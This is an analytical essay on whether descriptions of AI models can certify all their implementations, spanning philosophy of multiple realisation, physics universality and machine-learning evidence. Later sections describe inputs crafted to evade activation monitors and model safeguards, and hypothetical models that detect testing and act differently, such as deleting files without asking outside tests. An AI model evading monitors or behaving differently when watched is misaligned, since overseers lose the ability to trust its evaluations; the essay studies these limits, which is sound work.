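# Can a broad description of an AI model guarantee what every implementation of it will do?

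## Descriptions, implementations and guarantees

An AI model is usually too complicated to examine in full, so assessors work from a simplified description: its test scores, a summary of its behavior, or an account of how it works inside. They often apply what they find in one system to others that fit the same description. This can go wrong because two systems may fit the same description and still differ in ways it leaves out. The question is when a guarantee based on a description holds for every system that fits it.

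Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary code that sets out how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks it has reason to consider acceptable. The company must foresee no materially different way for harm to arise, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (within a small margin), and there must be no known difference between the two that could foreseeably raise the risk. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a company that trains three models of one family, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku,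 together and demonstrates that Opus is safe. The clause would let that demonstration count towards Sonnet, given similar safeguards. It would thus treat the scores and the absence of known differences as a description from which Sonnet's safety can be inferred.

### Networks, circuits and certificates

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network turns a list of numbers that encodes a text or an image into another list that encodes the answer. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, but the weights stay the same.

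Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until the model's outputs fit the training examples. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, and two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers with a network's weights know its formal specification exactly and can compute its output for any input, yet still cannot readily say how it solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components claimed to produce a given behaviour. They test these claims with interventions, in which they set a variable inside or outside the network to a chosen value and observe what follows.

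For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained small networks to track the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They ran a network on two different strings, replaced the activations of a few units in the first run with those from the second, and let the network continue. They counted the intervention as a success if the final answer matched the parity implied by the second string. A set of units with a high success rate carries the parity.

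A description of a system leaves out detail, so more than one system can fit it. A behavioural description covers only inputs and outputs, while a mechanistic description covers the internal steps or parts that produce the outputs. Any concrete system that fits a description is an implementation of it (philosophers say "realisation"), and all the systems that fit it make up its implementation class.

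Adding detail to a description narrows the range of implementations that fit it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to explain three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, by which algorithm, and in what physical material. The description "it performs addition" fits registers that work in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. "It adds decimal digits from the right and carries" excludes the binary machines but still fits a box of gears or a silicon chip.

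A certificate is evidence or proof that a stated property holds over a stated range of systems and conditions, with any error rate stated. Some certificates are exact. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) requires a finite piece of evidence that a checking procedure can verify in finite time. For instance, to certify that a program performs a forbidden operation, one gives the number of steps after which it does so, and the checker runs the program for that many steps. Other certificates are statistical. For He, Wu and colleagues, a certificate is a rule that asserts a claim about a mechanism and errs with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. The bound has to hold for every mechanism because one that held only for expected mechanisms would not protect against an unexpected one.

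### When a description settles a property

A description settles whether a system has a property if and only if either every system that fits the description has that property or none does.

Pérez-Acle proves a version of this for a gatekeeper who must let permitted computer programs run and block forbidden ones, but who sees only an abstract description of each program. The gatekeeper can do this with a list of approved descriptions if and only if no permitted program has the same description as a forbidden one.

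To prove this, first suppose a correct list exists. If two programs have the same description, it is either on the list or not, so both programs are permitted or both are forbidden. Conversely, suppose programs with the same description are always both permitted or both forbidden. Then a list of the descriptions of all permitted programs is correct. Every permitted program passes, and a forbidden program could pass only if it shared a description with a permitted one, which the assumption rules out.

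The argument applies to neural networks as well as programs, and to any property that a system either has or lacks, not just permission. If an implementation class is mixed, more evidence that a system belongs to it cannot show whether the system has the property. An assessor can either give the whole class one verdict and be wrong about some members, or withhold the verdict and certify only uniform classes. The second policy leaves some good systems uncertified, but its certifications are correct.

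Adding detail to a description helps only if the detail distinguishes between systems that behave differently. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with whole numbers and tests of the form "is n at least k?". A description that combines any finite number of these tests treats all numbers above the largest cutoff alike, so it cannot pick out the even numbers, whereas a single test for evenness can.

The proposition requires more than a single guarantee does, because the gatekeeper's list must be right for every description. An assessor of one system needs only that the implementations of that system's description either all have the property or all lack it. Someone still has to work out which is the case, and for some properties of programs no general procedure can do that.

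### Conformity and entailment

Using a description to guarantee that a system has some property takes two steps. The conformity step is to show that the system fits the description. The entailment step is to show that every system that fits the description has the property.

The conformity step and the entailment step can each fail while the other holds. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. Most published substantial safety documents, but none published information that would let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one in those documents. An outsider therefore cannot complete the conformity step, however sound the evaluation. The entailment step can fail even when a system fits its description perfectly. A model that passes a finite set of tests fits the description "passes these tests", but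 *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) stresses that systems that behave identically on the tests may behave differently on other inputs.

Broadening a description makes it easier to show that a system fits, but harder to guarantee anything about every system that does. Dropping a requirement keeps all the systems that already fitted and may admit others, which may lack properties the original systems shared. For example, it is easy to confirm that a system "is a neural network", but this implies almost nothing about its safety. A complete list of the weights, together with exact rules for the arithmetic, fixes the whole calculation. However, an assessor without access to the weights cannot check whether a system matches this description, and no network with different weights fits it.

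Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside cars and aircraft, faced the same trade-off when they began to write specifications as contracts. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines an implementation as a set of possible runs, and a contract as a guarantee of certain behaviour under certain assumptions. Every contract has a single largest implementation that satisfies it, and all the others contain only some of that implementation's runs. Checking the largest is therefore enough to show that no implementation of the contract ever does something forbidden, because the others contain no additional runs. It is not enough for a property such as "can sometimes complete the task", which the largest implementation may have and a smaller one may lack.

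The conditions of use are also part of the description. *Hypercontracts* (2021), a later theory of the same kind, treats a specification as a pair of sets, the environments in which a component must behave as required and the implementations that do so in all of them. If the set of environments is already as large as it can be for those implementations, adding another environment rules out some of the implementations. Similarly, if someone has assessed an AI model as an office assistant, extending the description to cover hospital use can rule out implementations that were acceptable for office work.

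### A worked example with three bits

A system takes three bits and should output their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A tester tries 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 and 101, and the system correctly answers 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The system could give either answer on each of the two untested inputs, 110 and 111, so four different functions fit the test results.

| Function | Output on 110 | Output on 111 | Number of inputs with output 1 |
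|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second function | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Third function | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fourth function | 1 | 0 | 4 |

"Outputs 1 on 100" holds for all four functions because the tester tried that input. "Outputs 1 on at least three inputs" is about all eight inputs, and the tester tried only six, but it also holds for all four functions because the record already contains three ones. "Outputs 1 on 111" holds for two functions and fails for the other two, so the record doesn't determine whether it is true, and repeating the same six tests would not help.

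How much a record settles can depend on the test results in it. Six tests can produce 64 different records, and each fits exactly four functions. The output on input 100 is settled under every record. Whether the function outputs at least three ones is settled under 43 records and open under the other 21. In those 21, the tester has seen one or two ones, so the answer depends on the function's outputs for the untested inputs.

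An assumption can replace the missing tests. Suppose the tester knows that the system adds up some fixed selection of the three bits and reports whether the sum is odd. The answers on 100, 010 and 001 then show that the selection includes every bit, so the system must compute parity and output 1 on 111. The assumption makes entailment easy, but the tester now has to show that the system really has this form. The six answers cannot show this, because the other three functions in the table give the same answers and do not have this form.

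If the tester also tries the last two inputs and both answers are correct, only one function remains, but many systems compute it. One is a lookup table that stores the eight answers. Another is a chain of two XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The first gate combines the first two bits, and the second combines that result with the third bit. The chain computes the parity of the first two bits as an intermediate step, but the table doesn't, so a complete description of a system's behaviour doesn't determine whether it performs that step.

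Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's. As an explanation of the lookup table, the two-gate chain is only behaviourally faithful.

Trained networks can also reach perfect accuracy on the same task with circuits of different sizes. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 networks on the running-parity task, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, the researchers then tried every set of internal units to find the smallest set on which interventions succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

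### How far a guarantee reaches

"Every implementation" can mean at least three things, and a guarantee has to state which.

The narrowest range of implementations is one set of weights run on different machines. The stored numbers are identical, but chips may round differently or add in a different order, and the resulting small differences in the activations can occasionally change an output. The software around the weights may also differ. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the parts that a company can alter after release include system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), safety filters and the rules that decide which model handles a request. Compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the stored numbers themselves. The word "model" does not reliably distinguish these cases. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*,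 one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safeguards, although comparisons between models refer to a single version of each.

A wider range includes networks that share a design, training data and training procedure and differ only in their random seed. He, Wu and colleagues examined five such networks, built like GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. All five answered at least 98.9% of the cases correctly. At a success threshold of 0.95, however, some needed two attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) to convey the answer, and others needed three. A certificate stating how many heads one network needs would therefore be false for some of the others. An assessor can train several such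 networks, examine each and estimate how often a property holds. That supports a claim about most networks trained this way, but a claim about all of them needs a further argument.

The widest range is every system that fits the description, including hand-written programs, lookup tables and models that nobody has built yet. This range has no natural population to sample from, and testing more examples can refute a guarantee but cannot establish it. The guarantee has to follow logically from the description itself, as it does for the three-bit system. Any system that gives the six recorded answers outputs 1 on at least three inputs, whether it is made of gates, gears or a billion weights.

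## Can kinds with many realisations support generalisations?

Scientists usually reach a generalisation by testing samples rather than by deriving it from a definition. They find that several samples of copper conduct electricity, and expect the next one to conduct it too. Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if the cases that fit it give some reason to expect that the next case will fit it too. Some true generalisations are not projectible. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) gives the example "all the coins in my pockets are copper", which one verifies by checking every coin.

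If a description of an AI model supported projection, an assessor could examine a few implementations and expect the others to be similar. This would be weaker than a guarantee, but useful where no proof is available. Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind have argued about whether projection works when the members of a kind are built in different ways.

### Putnam and Fodor

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. On that theory, pain is a particular physical-chemical state, so every creature in pain must be in that state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would therefore all have to share the same state when in pain, despite their different brains. Putnam argued that, as an empirical matter, they do not.

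Jerry Fodor, among others, compared minds to computers. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), Block explains that electronic, mechanical and hydraulic machines can all compute square roots, so computing a square root is not an electronic property. If thinking is similar, it is not a property of neurons either. Philosophers call such properties multiply realisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists the electronic states of suitably programmed computers and the "green slime" of extraterrestrials among the possible realisations of pain.

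Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), opposed the view that every science will eventually reduce to physics. As Kim reconstructs his argument, a reduction of psychology has to match each psychological kind with a physical kind that occurs, by law, in exactly the same cases. The only physical match for pain is a list of alternatives, such as one state in human brains, another in reptile brains, or another in Martian brains. Fodor held that this list is not a kind, because kinds are what the laws of a science are about. Psychology would therefore keep its own kinds and laws.

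Putnam later gave an example that shows the appeal of this view. A solid, rigid, round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. This holds for wood, metal and glass, and can be explained without mentioning particles. Block, who retells the example, concedes that the explanation is mostly geometry. The entailment step is then a proof, which covers every peg that fits the description. A psychological generalisation such as "sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety" has no such proof, so its support has to come from observed cases.

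### Kim's argument

Kim granted that mental states may have many realisations, but he thought Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. He argued that if the physical states that realise pain are too varied to form a kind, and pain occurs exactly when one of them occurs, then pain should also be too varied to form a kind.

He argues that a kind supports projection from observed to unobserved cases only if its members share causal powers, meaning that they produce similar effects in similar circumstances. In his view, the members of a multiply realised kind do not share causal powers, so such kinds do not support projection.

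Kim uses jade to show why projection needs shared causal powers. Two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade. Suppose people examine millions of jade samples and find them all green, then discover that every sample was jadeite. The samples strongly support "jadeite is green", but they are no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two generalisations, one of which nobody has tested.

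Block gives a medical version. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped all of them. Each of these people belongs to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category supported projection, these results would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, including people with lupus, whom nobody has studied.

A kind can support generalisations even if it can be described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds are good evidence that emeralds elsewhere are green, because the two groups are alike in the respects that matter. The two minerals called jade, jadeite and nephrite, are different chemical kinds. Since a mineral's microstructure explains many of its other properties, findings about one are weaker evidence about the other.

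Kim argues that multiply realised kinds lack shared causal powers. He relies on what he calls the causal inheritance principle, which says that on any given occasion a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. Any further power would have no physical explanation, which Kim thinks a serious physicalist could not accept. Human pain therefore has the powers of a human brain state, while Martian pain has those of a Martian one. If random sharp pains make humans anxious, this is because of how human brains are wired, so it gives no reason to expect the same of Martians.

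Kim thought psychology could still be scientific, because each species, or each type of physical structure, could have its own psychology, which its physiology would explain. Millikan points out in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots would then have to be different sciences. Even a species may be too broad a category. Kim says that a science of human psychology is possible only because humans happen not to differ hugely in the physical respects that matter, and he suspects that they are less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model.

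For AI models, Kim would advise narrowing the description until its implementations work the same way. It might have to be much narrower, since even the small parity networks that He, Wu and colleagues trained had circuits of different sizes.

### What different realisations have in common

McClamrock rejected Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed* soon after Kim published it, and Fodor replied to him in 1997. According to Block, Fodor distinguished kinds with a closed list of possible realisations from kinds with an open one. Jade's list is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while pain's is open because silicon creatures might feel pain, even if none exist. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, since an open list seems even less likely to support projection than a closed one.

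Fodor's reply also asked why there is anything except physics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavers between an epistemological and a metaphysical reading of the other sciences' independence from physics. Even if the epistemological reading were true, and people could never work out psychology from physics, it would not follow that any psychological law covers both humans and Martians.

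Block himself replies that the realisations of a mental state may have more in common than Kim assumes. He argues that laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the "Disney Principle" because teacups talk in Disney films, but real teacups lack the structure that talking requires. He guesses, for example, that nothing entirely liquid or gaseous could think.

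Selection, learning and design also produce similarities among different realisations of a kind. Pens work in many different ways, but they do not dissolve in their own ink, because designers avoid making pens that would. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they had to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information it carried. Only some materials are transparent enough for this, so the laws of nature limit which eyes selection can produce.

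These pressures affect some properties more than others. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how likely an animal or person is to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one. In the data he examined, which included colour perception in pigeons and Morse code perception in people, this probability fell roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two stimuli. Shepard showed that a good engineer would build in the same curve, given simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. Block would expect to find the curve in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

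Other properties are by-products of how a particular system is built. After losing a hand, some people feel touches on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas that serve the hand and the cheek are next to each other. There is little reason to expect this in a creature with a different brain.

Block concludes that how well a kind supports generalisations depends on the property being generalised. He also admits that nobody knows how strong the constraints are, and that plausible stories about selection are easy to invent. For example, pain that grabs attention might help a creature look after an injury, but it would not help someone with a sprained ankle escape from a bear.

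Block's distinction fits the parity networks, because training rewarded correct answers but not any particular number of units. An assessor who generalises from one trained network to another therefore has more reason to expect the same selected behaviour than the same internal by-products. Behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples may also be a by-product, in which case Block's account gives little support for generalising about it.

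*The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for widespread multiple realisation is much weaker than philosophers have assumed. Fodor and Kim both accept that multiple realisation is widespread. If the paper is right, the problem may be less pressing for animal minds, but it would remain for neural networks, where researchers can train many versions and compare them.

### Universality in physics

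Some physical systems differ greatly in their details but share certain properties, and a theory explains why. Physicists call this universality. It is central to the philosopher Robert Batterman's account of how large-scale descriptions can hold across different microscopic systems.

The Ising model of a magnet is a standard case. It is a grid of spins, each either +1 or −1, in which neighbours tend to align. At low temperatures most spins point the same way, and above a critical temperature T<sub>c</sub> the order disappears. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which spins remain correlated. Near the critical temperature it follows

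ξ ∼ |T − T<sub>c</sub>|<sup>−ν</sup>

where ν is called a critical exponent. In two dimensions ν is exactly 1, so halving the gap to the critical temperature doubles the correlation length. Some gases and alloys have the same critical exponents, although their parts are quite different.

The explanation comes from the renormalisation group method. Physicists divide the grid into small blocks, replace each block with a single spin, work out how the new spins interact, and repeat. If each step rescales lengths by a factor b, it multiplies a small difference in the interactions by b<sup>y</sup>, where y depends on the type of difference. With b = 2, a difference with y = −1 halves at each step and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, while a difference with y = 1 doubles at each step.

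Physicists call a difference "irrelevant" if it shrinks over repeated steps and "relevant" if it grows. Two systems that differ only in irrelevant ways approach the same fixed point, a set of interactions that further steps leave unchanged. They therefore have the same critical exponents and belong to the same universality class. Whether a system belongs to the two-dimensional Ising class depends on features such as its number of dimensions, the symmetry between up and down, and sufficiently short-range interactions, but not on the shape of its lattice.

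Universality shows that two systems may share the causal powers a generalisation needs even if they are built differently. Kim could reply that the magnet and the alloy do share causal powers, which come from their symmetry and short-range interactions. He could then keep his claim that projection needs shared powers, but he could no longer assume that every multiply realised kind lacks them. One would have to find out, for each kind and each property, whether the differences in construction matter. Even within the Ising class they matter for some properties, such as the critical temperature, which depends on the lattice.

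### Freeborn's criterion

In *Certifying Learned Variables*, Freeborn (2026) uses this idea to judge quantities that machine learning finds in physical data. Such a quantity may predict a material's behaviour even though nobody knows what it measures. But successful prediction alone is not enough reason to trust it. A classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow may do well at first, then misclassify a husky photographed in the snow.

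Freeborn considers the relationship between the learned quantity and the behaviour it is supposed to govern. A physical theory divides possible changes into relevant ones, which may alter this relationship, and irrelevant ones, which should leave it intact. A change may affect the system's surroundings or replace the system with another. He then defines three terms:

- An effective variable is a quantity whose governing relationship holds under every irrelevant change.
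- A proxy is a quantity whose governing relationship fails under at least one irrelevant change.
- A certificate is a warrant for believing that the relationship holds under every irrelevant change, where the range of those changes is independent of the evidence for this.

A certificate has to support the relationship under every irrelevant change, but accurate predictions support it only under the changes that the available data cover. More data from the same source may cover more of these changes, but cannot show what happens under those it leaves out.

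The range has to be independent because otherwise a researcher could excuse every failure by calling the change relevant. A universality class meets this requirement. Physicists can check a system's dimension, symmetry and range of interaction before they measure its critical behaviour. The theory then predicts that every system with these features approaches the same fixed point, which could turn out to be false. If physicists instead defined the class as "all systems with ν = 1", the claim that its members have ν = 1 would be true by definition.

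A theory without a fixed point can also supply the range if it specifies in advance which changes should not matter. Freeborn considers this weaker because the link between the class and its shared behaviour then rests on successful predictions and experiments rather than on a common structure.

Freeborn uses "certificate" more loosely than He, Wu and colleagues do. His certificates have no stated error rate, and later evidence can overturn them by showing that the reasoning was unreliable or the range was wrong. A quantity without a certificate may be a proxy, or it may be an effective variable that nobody can yet certify.

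### A magnet and a glass

Freeborn's example of success is a neural network that Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained in 2018 on samples from the two-dimensional Ising model. The network had to compress a small block of spins into one variable while keeping as much information as possible about distant spins. The researchers ignored a buffer zone around the block so the network could not succeed by recording short-range detail. They did not give it the energy formula or the exponent.

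The network learned to assign each block the value held by most of its spins, a rule physicists already knew. The researchers applied this rule repeatedly and estimated ν at 1.0 ± 0.15, consistent with the exact value of 1. Gökmen and colleagues (2021) applied the same strategy to a model in which tiles cover pairs of neighbouring sites. They recovered the smooth field that describes the tiles at large scales, and obtained 1.00037 for a scaling exponent whose theoretical value is 1.

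These results cover only a few models, so on their own they would not certify anything about a whole universality class. Freeborn combines them with two pieces of theory. The renormalisation group determines which changes are irrelevant, and Gordon and colleagues (2021) show that, under suitable assumptions, this training objective retains the quantities that dominate at long distances. Freeborn uses the numerical estimates to check that the procedure works in practice. The certificate covers systems in the Ising class that nobody has run through the network, but not a change of dimension or the addition of long-range forces.

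Freeborn contrasts this with softness, a quantity that Cubuk and colleagues introduced in 2015 to study liquids that cool into glass. They described how each particle's neighbours were arranged with a list of numbers, F, and trained a classifier to separate particles about to rearrange from those that stayed in place. Softness is the classifier's score, S = w·F − b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training. In later simulations, about 90% of the particles about to rearrange had positive softness. Softness also appeared to track the energy barrier a particle must overcome to rearrange.

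Softness does not qualify because there is no agreed theory of which changes in material, density or preparation should leave its relationship with the barrier intact. Researchers cannot replace such a theory with a list of the glasses in which softness predicts well, because the list would be based on the successes it is supposed to explain.

Good predictions may also be a poor guide to the underlying physics. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024) applied the softness procedure to a model whose true energy barrier they knew. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure consistently underestimated the barrier, although its predictions remained accurate.

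Freeborn does not conclude that softness is a proxy. A future theory might predict, for example, that changing the density alters the spread of softness values but not the form of the relationship between softness and the barrier. If researchers tested this and other predictions across new materials and the relationship held, softness could qualify for a certificate.

### The dispute over neural networks

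Some AI safety researchers argue that multiple realisation limits what mechanistic interpretability can contribute to safety. They question whether one can divide an AI system into causal parts and reliably predict its behaviour from them. If many internal processes can produce the same behaviour, a monitor designed to detect one of them may miss the others.

Two experiments by Bailey and colleagues (2024) support this concern. The first tested monitors that check a network's activations for signs of harmful output. The researchers searched for inputs that made the network produce such output while its activations looked harmless. The monitors missed nearly all of these cases, and the attacks still got past the network's own safeguards more than 90% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained the monitor on all the earlier attacks, and more than 70 times they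 found new inputs that evaded it.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) switched off individual layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts. Other parts of the network compensated, typically restoring about 70% of the original output.

Bailey and colleagues were looking for disguises, so their experiment shows that alternative activation patterns exist, but not how often they arise in ordinary use. The compensation in Chinchilla arose without any training designed to produce it. Neither experiment shows that the alternatives have nothing in common, so a broader description might cover them.

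Studying a single network can still be useful when a kind has many realisations. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) describes someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching a game. The front-row pieces all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. This clue is useful even though chess could also be played with coconuts of assorted sizes. Similarly, the internals of one network can suggest a description that may apply to others, but researchers still have to check whether it does.

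Another reply is that some outcomes are predictable without the details. Nobody can foresee all the moves of AlphaZero, a strong chess program, without running it, but someone who knows that it searches ahead effectively and favours winning positions can predict that it will usually win. Researchers might similarly find that a network checks whether it is still in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the answer. That would be an important warning even if they could not predict any particular output. The person who proposed this example called it unrealistically optimistic, but saw no argument that ruled it out.

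Critics answered that detecting the dangers researchers can already imagine would not rule out every harmful outcome, especially those that arise as a system interacts with the world over a long time. Another participant objected that the debate confused predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions with predictions that are guaranteed to. Chemists make many predictions that are likely to hold, but almost no science outside fundamental physics has guaranteed ones.

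The chess example works because many sequences of moves lead to a win. The same observer could not predict that the program will never sacrifice its queen, since a single unforeseen move would make that prediction false. A safety requirement that a model must never do something resembles the prediction about the queen, while a requirement about its average performance is closer to the prediction about winning.

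A universality class for networks would need features that assessors could check in advance and a theory of which other differences do not matter. Even the random seed, which seems like an irrelevant difference, affected the mechanism in the networks built like GPT-2 small, though it had little effect on accuracy.

There is not yet an accepted theory of which properties of a large language model will stay the same when the random seed changes, let alone when the design or training data changes. Some researchers are trying to adapt renormalisation to neural networks. Others have found that separately trained networks learn similar features, although overlapping training data might explain the similarity.

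Predicting well is also not enough to certify a simple description. In many models with large numbers of parameters, predictions depend mainly on a few combinations of those parameters, a property physicists call sloppiness. Freeborn points out that sloppiness can explain why a short description works without identifying a class of systems for which it will continue to work. He expects that learned variables will often remain useful but uncertified in fields that lack a theory identifying such a class. His examples come from physics and molecular biology, but descriptions of large networks, like softness, currently seem to be useful but uncertified.

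The EU code's clause on similarly safe models faces the same difficulty. Similar scores and no known risky differences are weaker grounds for inferring safety than a theory that shows the remaining differences are irrelevant. To infer that Sonnet is safe because Opus is, an assessor would need an independent reason to think the differences between them do not affect the risk in question.

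## What a record of behaviour guarantees

The EU code's clause on similarly safe models relies heavily on benchmark scores, which summarise how a model behaved in tests. A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the model can be expected to fail, if the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and that one use does not affect another. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is

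(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a system has a 0.1% chance of failing each test, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is about 5%, and it is lower if the system fails more often. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 0.1% of the time. Surgeons can use the same calculation for complications that have not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for this. After n cases without the event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is 3/n, if n is above 30. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

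A popular AI product may be used a million times a day. For such a product, 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day, though the real number may be much lower or even zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests. A system that fails once in a million uses would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time.

The bound also assumes that real use resembles the tests. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the tests left out, the system could fail on every one of them without affecting the record. The bound on the overall failure rate then rises to about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures a day. The bound is even less reliable against attackers, who search for inputs that cause failures instead of choosing inputs at random.

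### Equal scores from different models

The rule of three concerns a single system, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked whether systems with equal scores are interchangeable. Developers usually set aside some data before training and score the finished model on it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on this held-out data. The score then describes all of these models.

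They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%.

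D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common neural network for classifying images, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They then ran stress tests on the copies, which probe behaviour that the held-out data do not cover. Some tests used distorted ImageNet pictures, and another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

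| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The lower averages could come from a weakness that all 50 copies share. But the wider spread shows that the held-out score did not determine how well each copy would handle distorted pictures. The spread was about twenty times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's held-out accuracy gave little indication of how it would do on distorted pictures.

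The problem persisted in larger models. The researchers took a bigger network, already trained on 300 million images, and made 30 versions of it by training it further on ImageNet. Their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on pictures with changed contrast.

Some of the differences could matter to users. In one experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out which person a pronoun referred to. Their associations between gender and profession followed the actual share of women in each profession to different degrees, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. In another experiment, ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

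An assessor who trains several models and tests each one can apply the rule of three to models as well as to uses. If 50 networks trained with different seeds all had some property, up to about 6% of the networks the training procedure produces could still lack it, at 95% confidence.

D'Amour and colleagues studied models that happen to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Later work also considers systems that behave differently when someone is testing them.

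### The alignment verifiability theorem

Santos-Grueiro asks whether tests can establish that a system is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every situation and not only under test. His theorem has four premises, one of which is part of his definition of a behavioural test:

- The tests are finite, so the evaluator sees the system in only some of the situations it could meet.
- The evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, and has no evidence about the system's internals.
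- The system can respond to a signal that is more common in testing than in use, or the reverse. The signal need not be conclusive. Stilted wording or made-up file names would do.
- The candidates include at least two systems that behave identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no test of this kind can show which of the two systems the evaluator has.

Suppose one assistant always asks before deleting files, while another asks only if the file names look artificial, as they do in every test. The probability of any test transcript depends on what the evaluator sends and how the assistant responds at each step. Both assistants respond the same way to everything in the tests, so every transcript is equally likely from either. Any rule for passing or failing transcripts therefore passes both assistants equally often.

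The proof depends mainly on the fourth premise, which can hold even if neither system can recognise a test, as in the three-bit example. If neither assistant could recognise tests, and the evaluator drew requests at random from real use, a difference that affected more than 0.1% of uses would probably appear within 3,000 tests. Test recognition also undermines this statistical bound, because an assistant that recognises tests can respond correctly to all 3,000 requests and incorrectly when users send the same ones.

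Santos-Grueiro also limits how large this effect can be. Let R be the regime, either testing or use, and let Z be everything the system observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if testing and use look identical. If the two regimes are equally likely, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the system can always tell them apart. Let V be the largest difference, between testing and use, in the probability of any set of outputs. Then

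V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

If I(Z; R) is 0.005, no type of output can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one regime than in the other. Lowering that limit to 0.1 points, to match the bound from 3,000 clean tests, would require an I(Z; R) of at most 0.0000005. If the system can always distinguish the regimes, the formula puts no limit on the difference.

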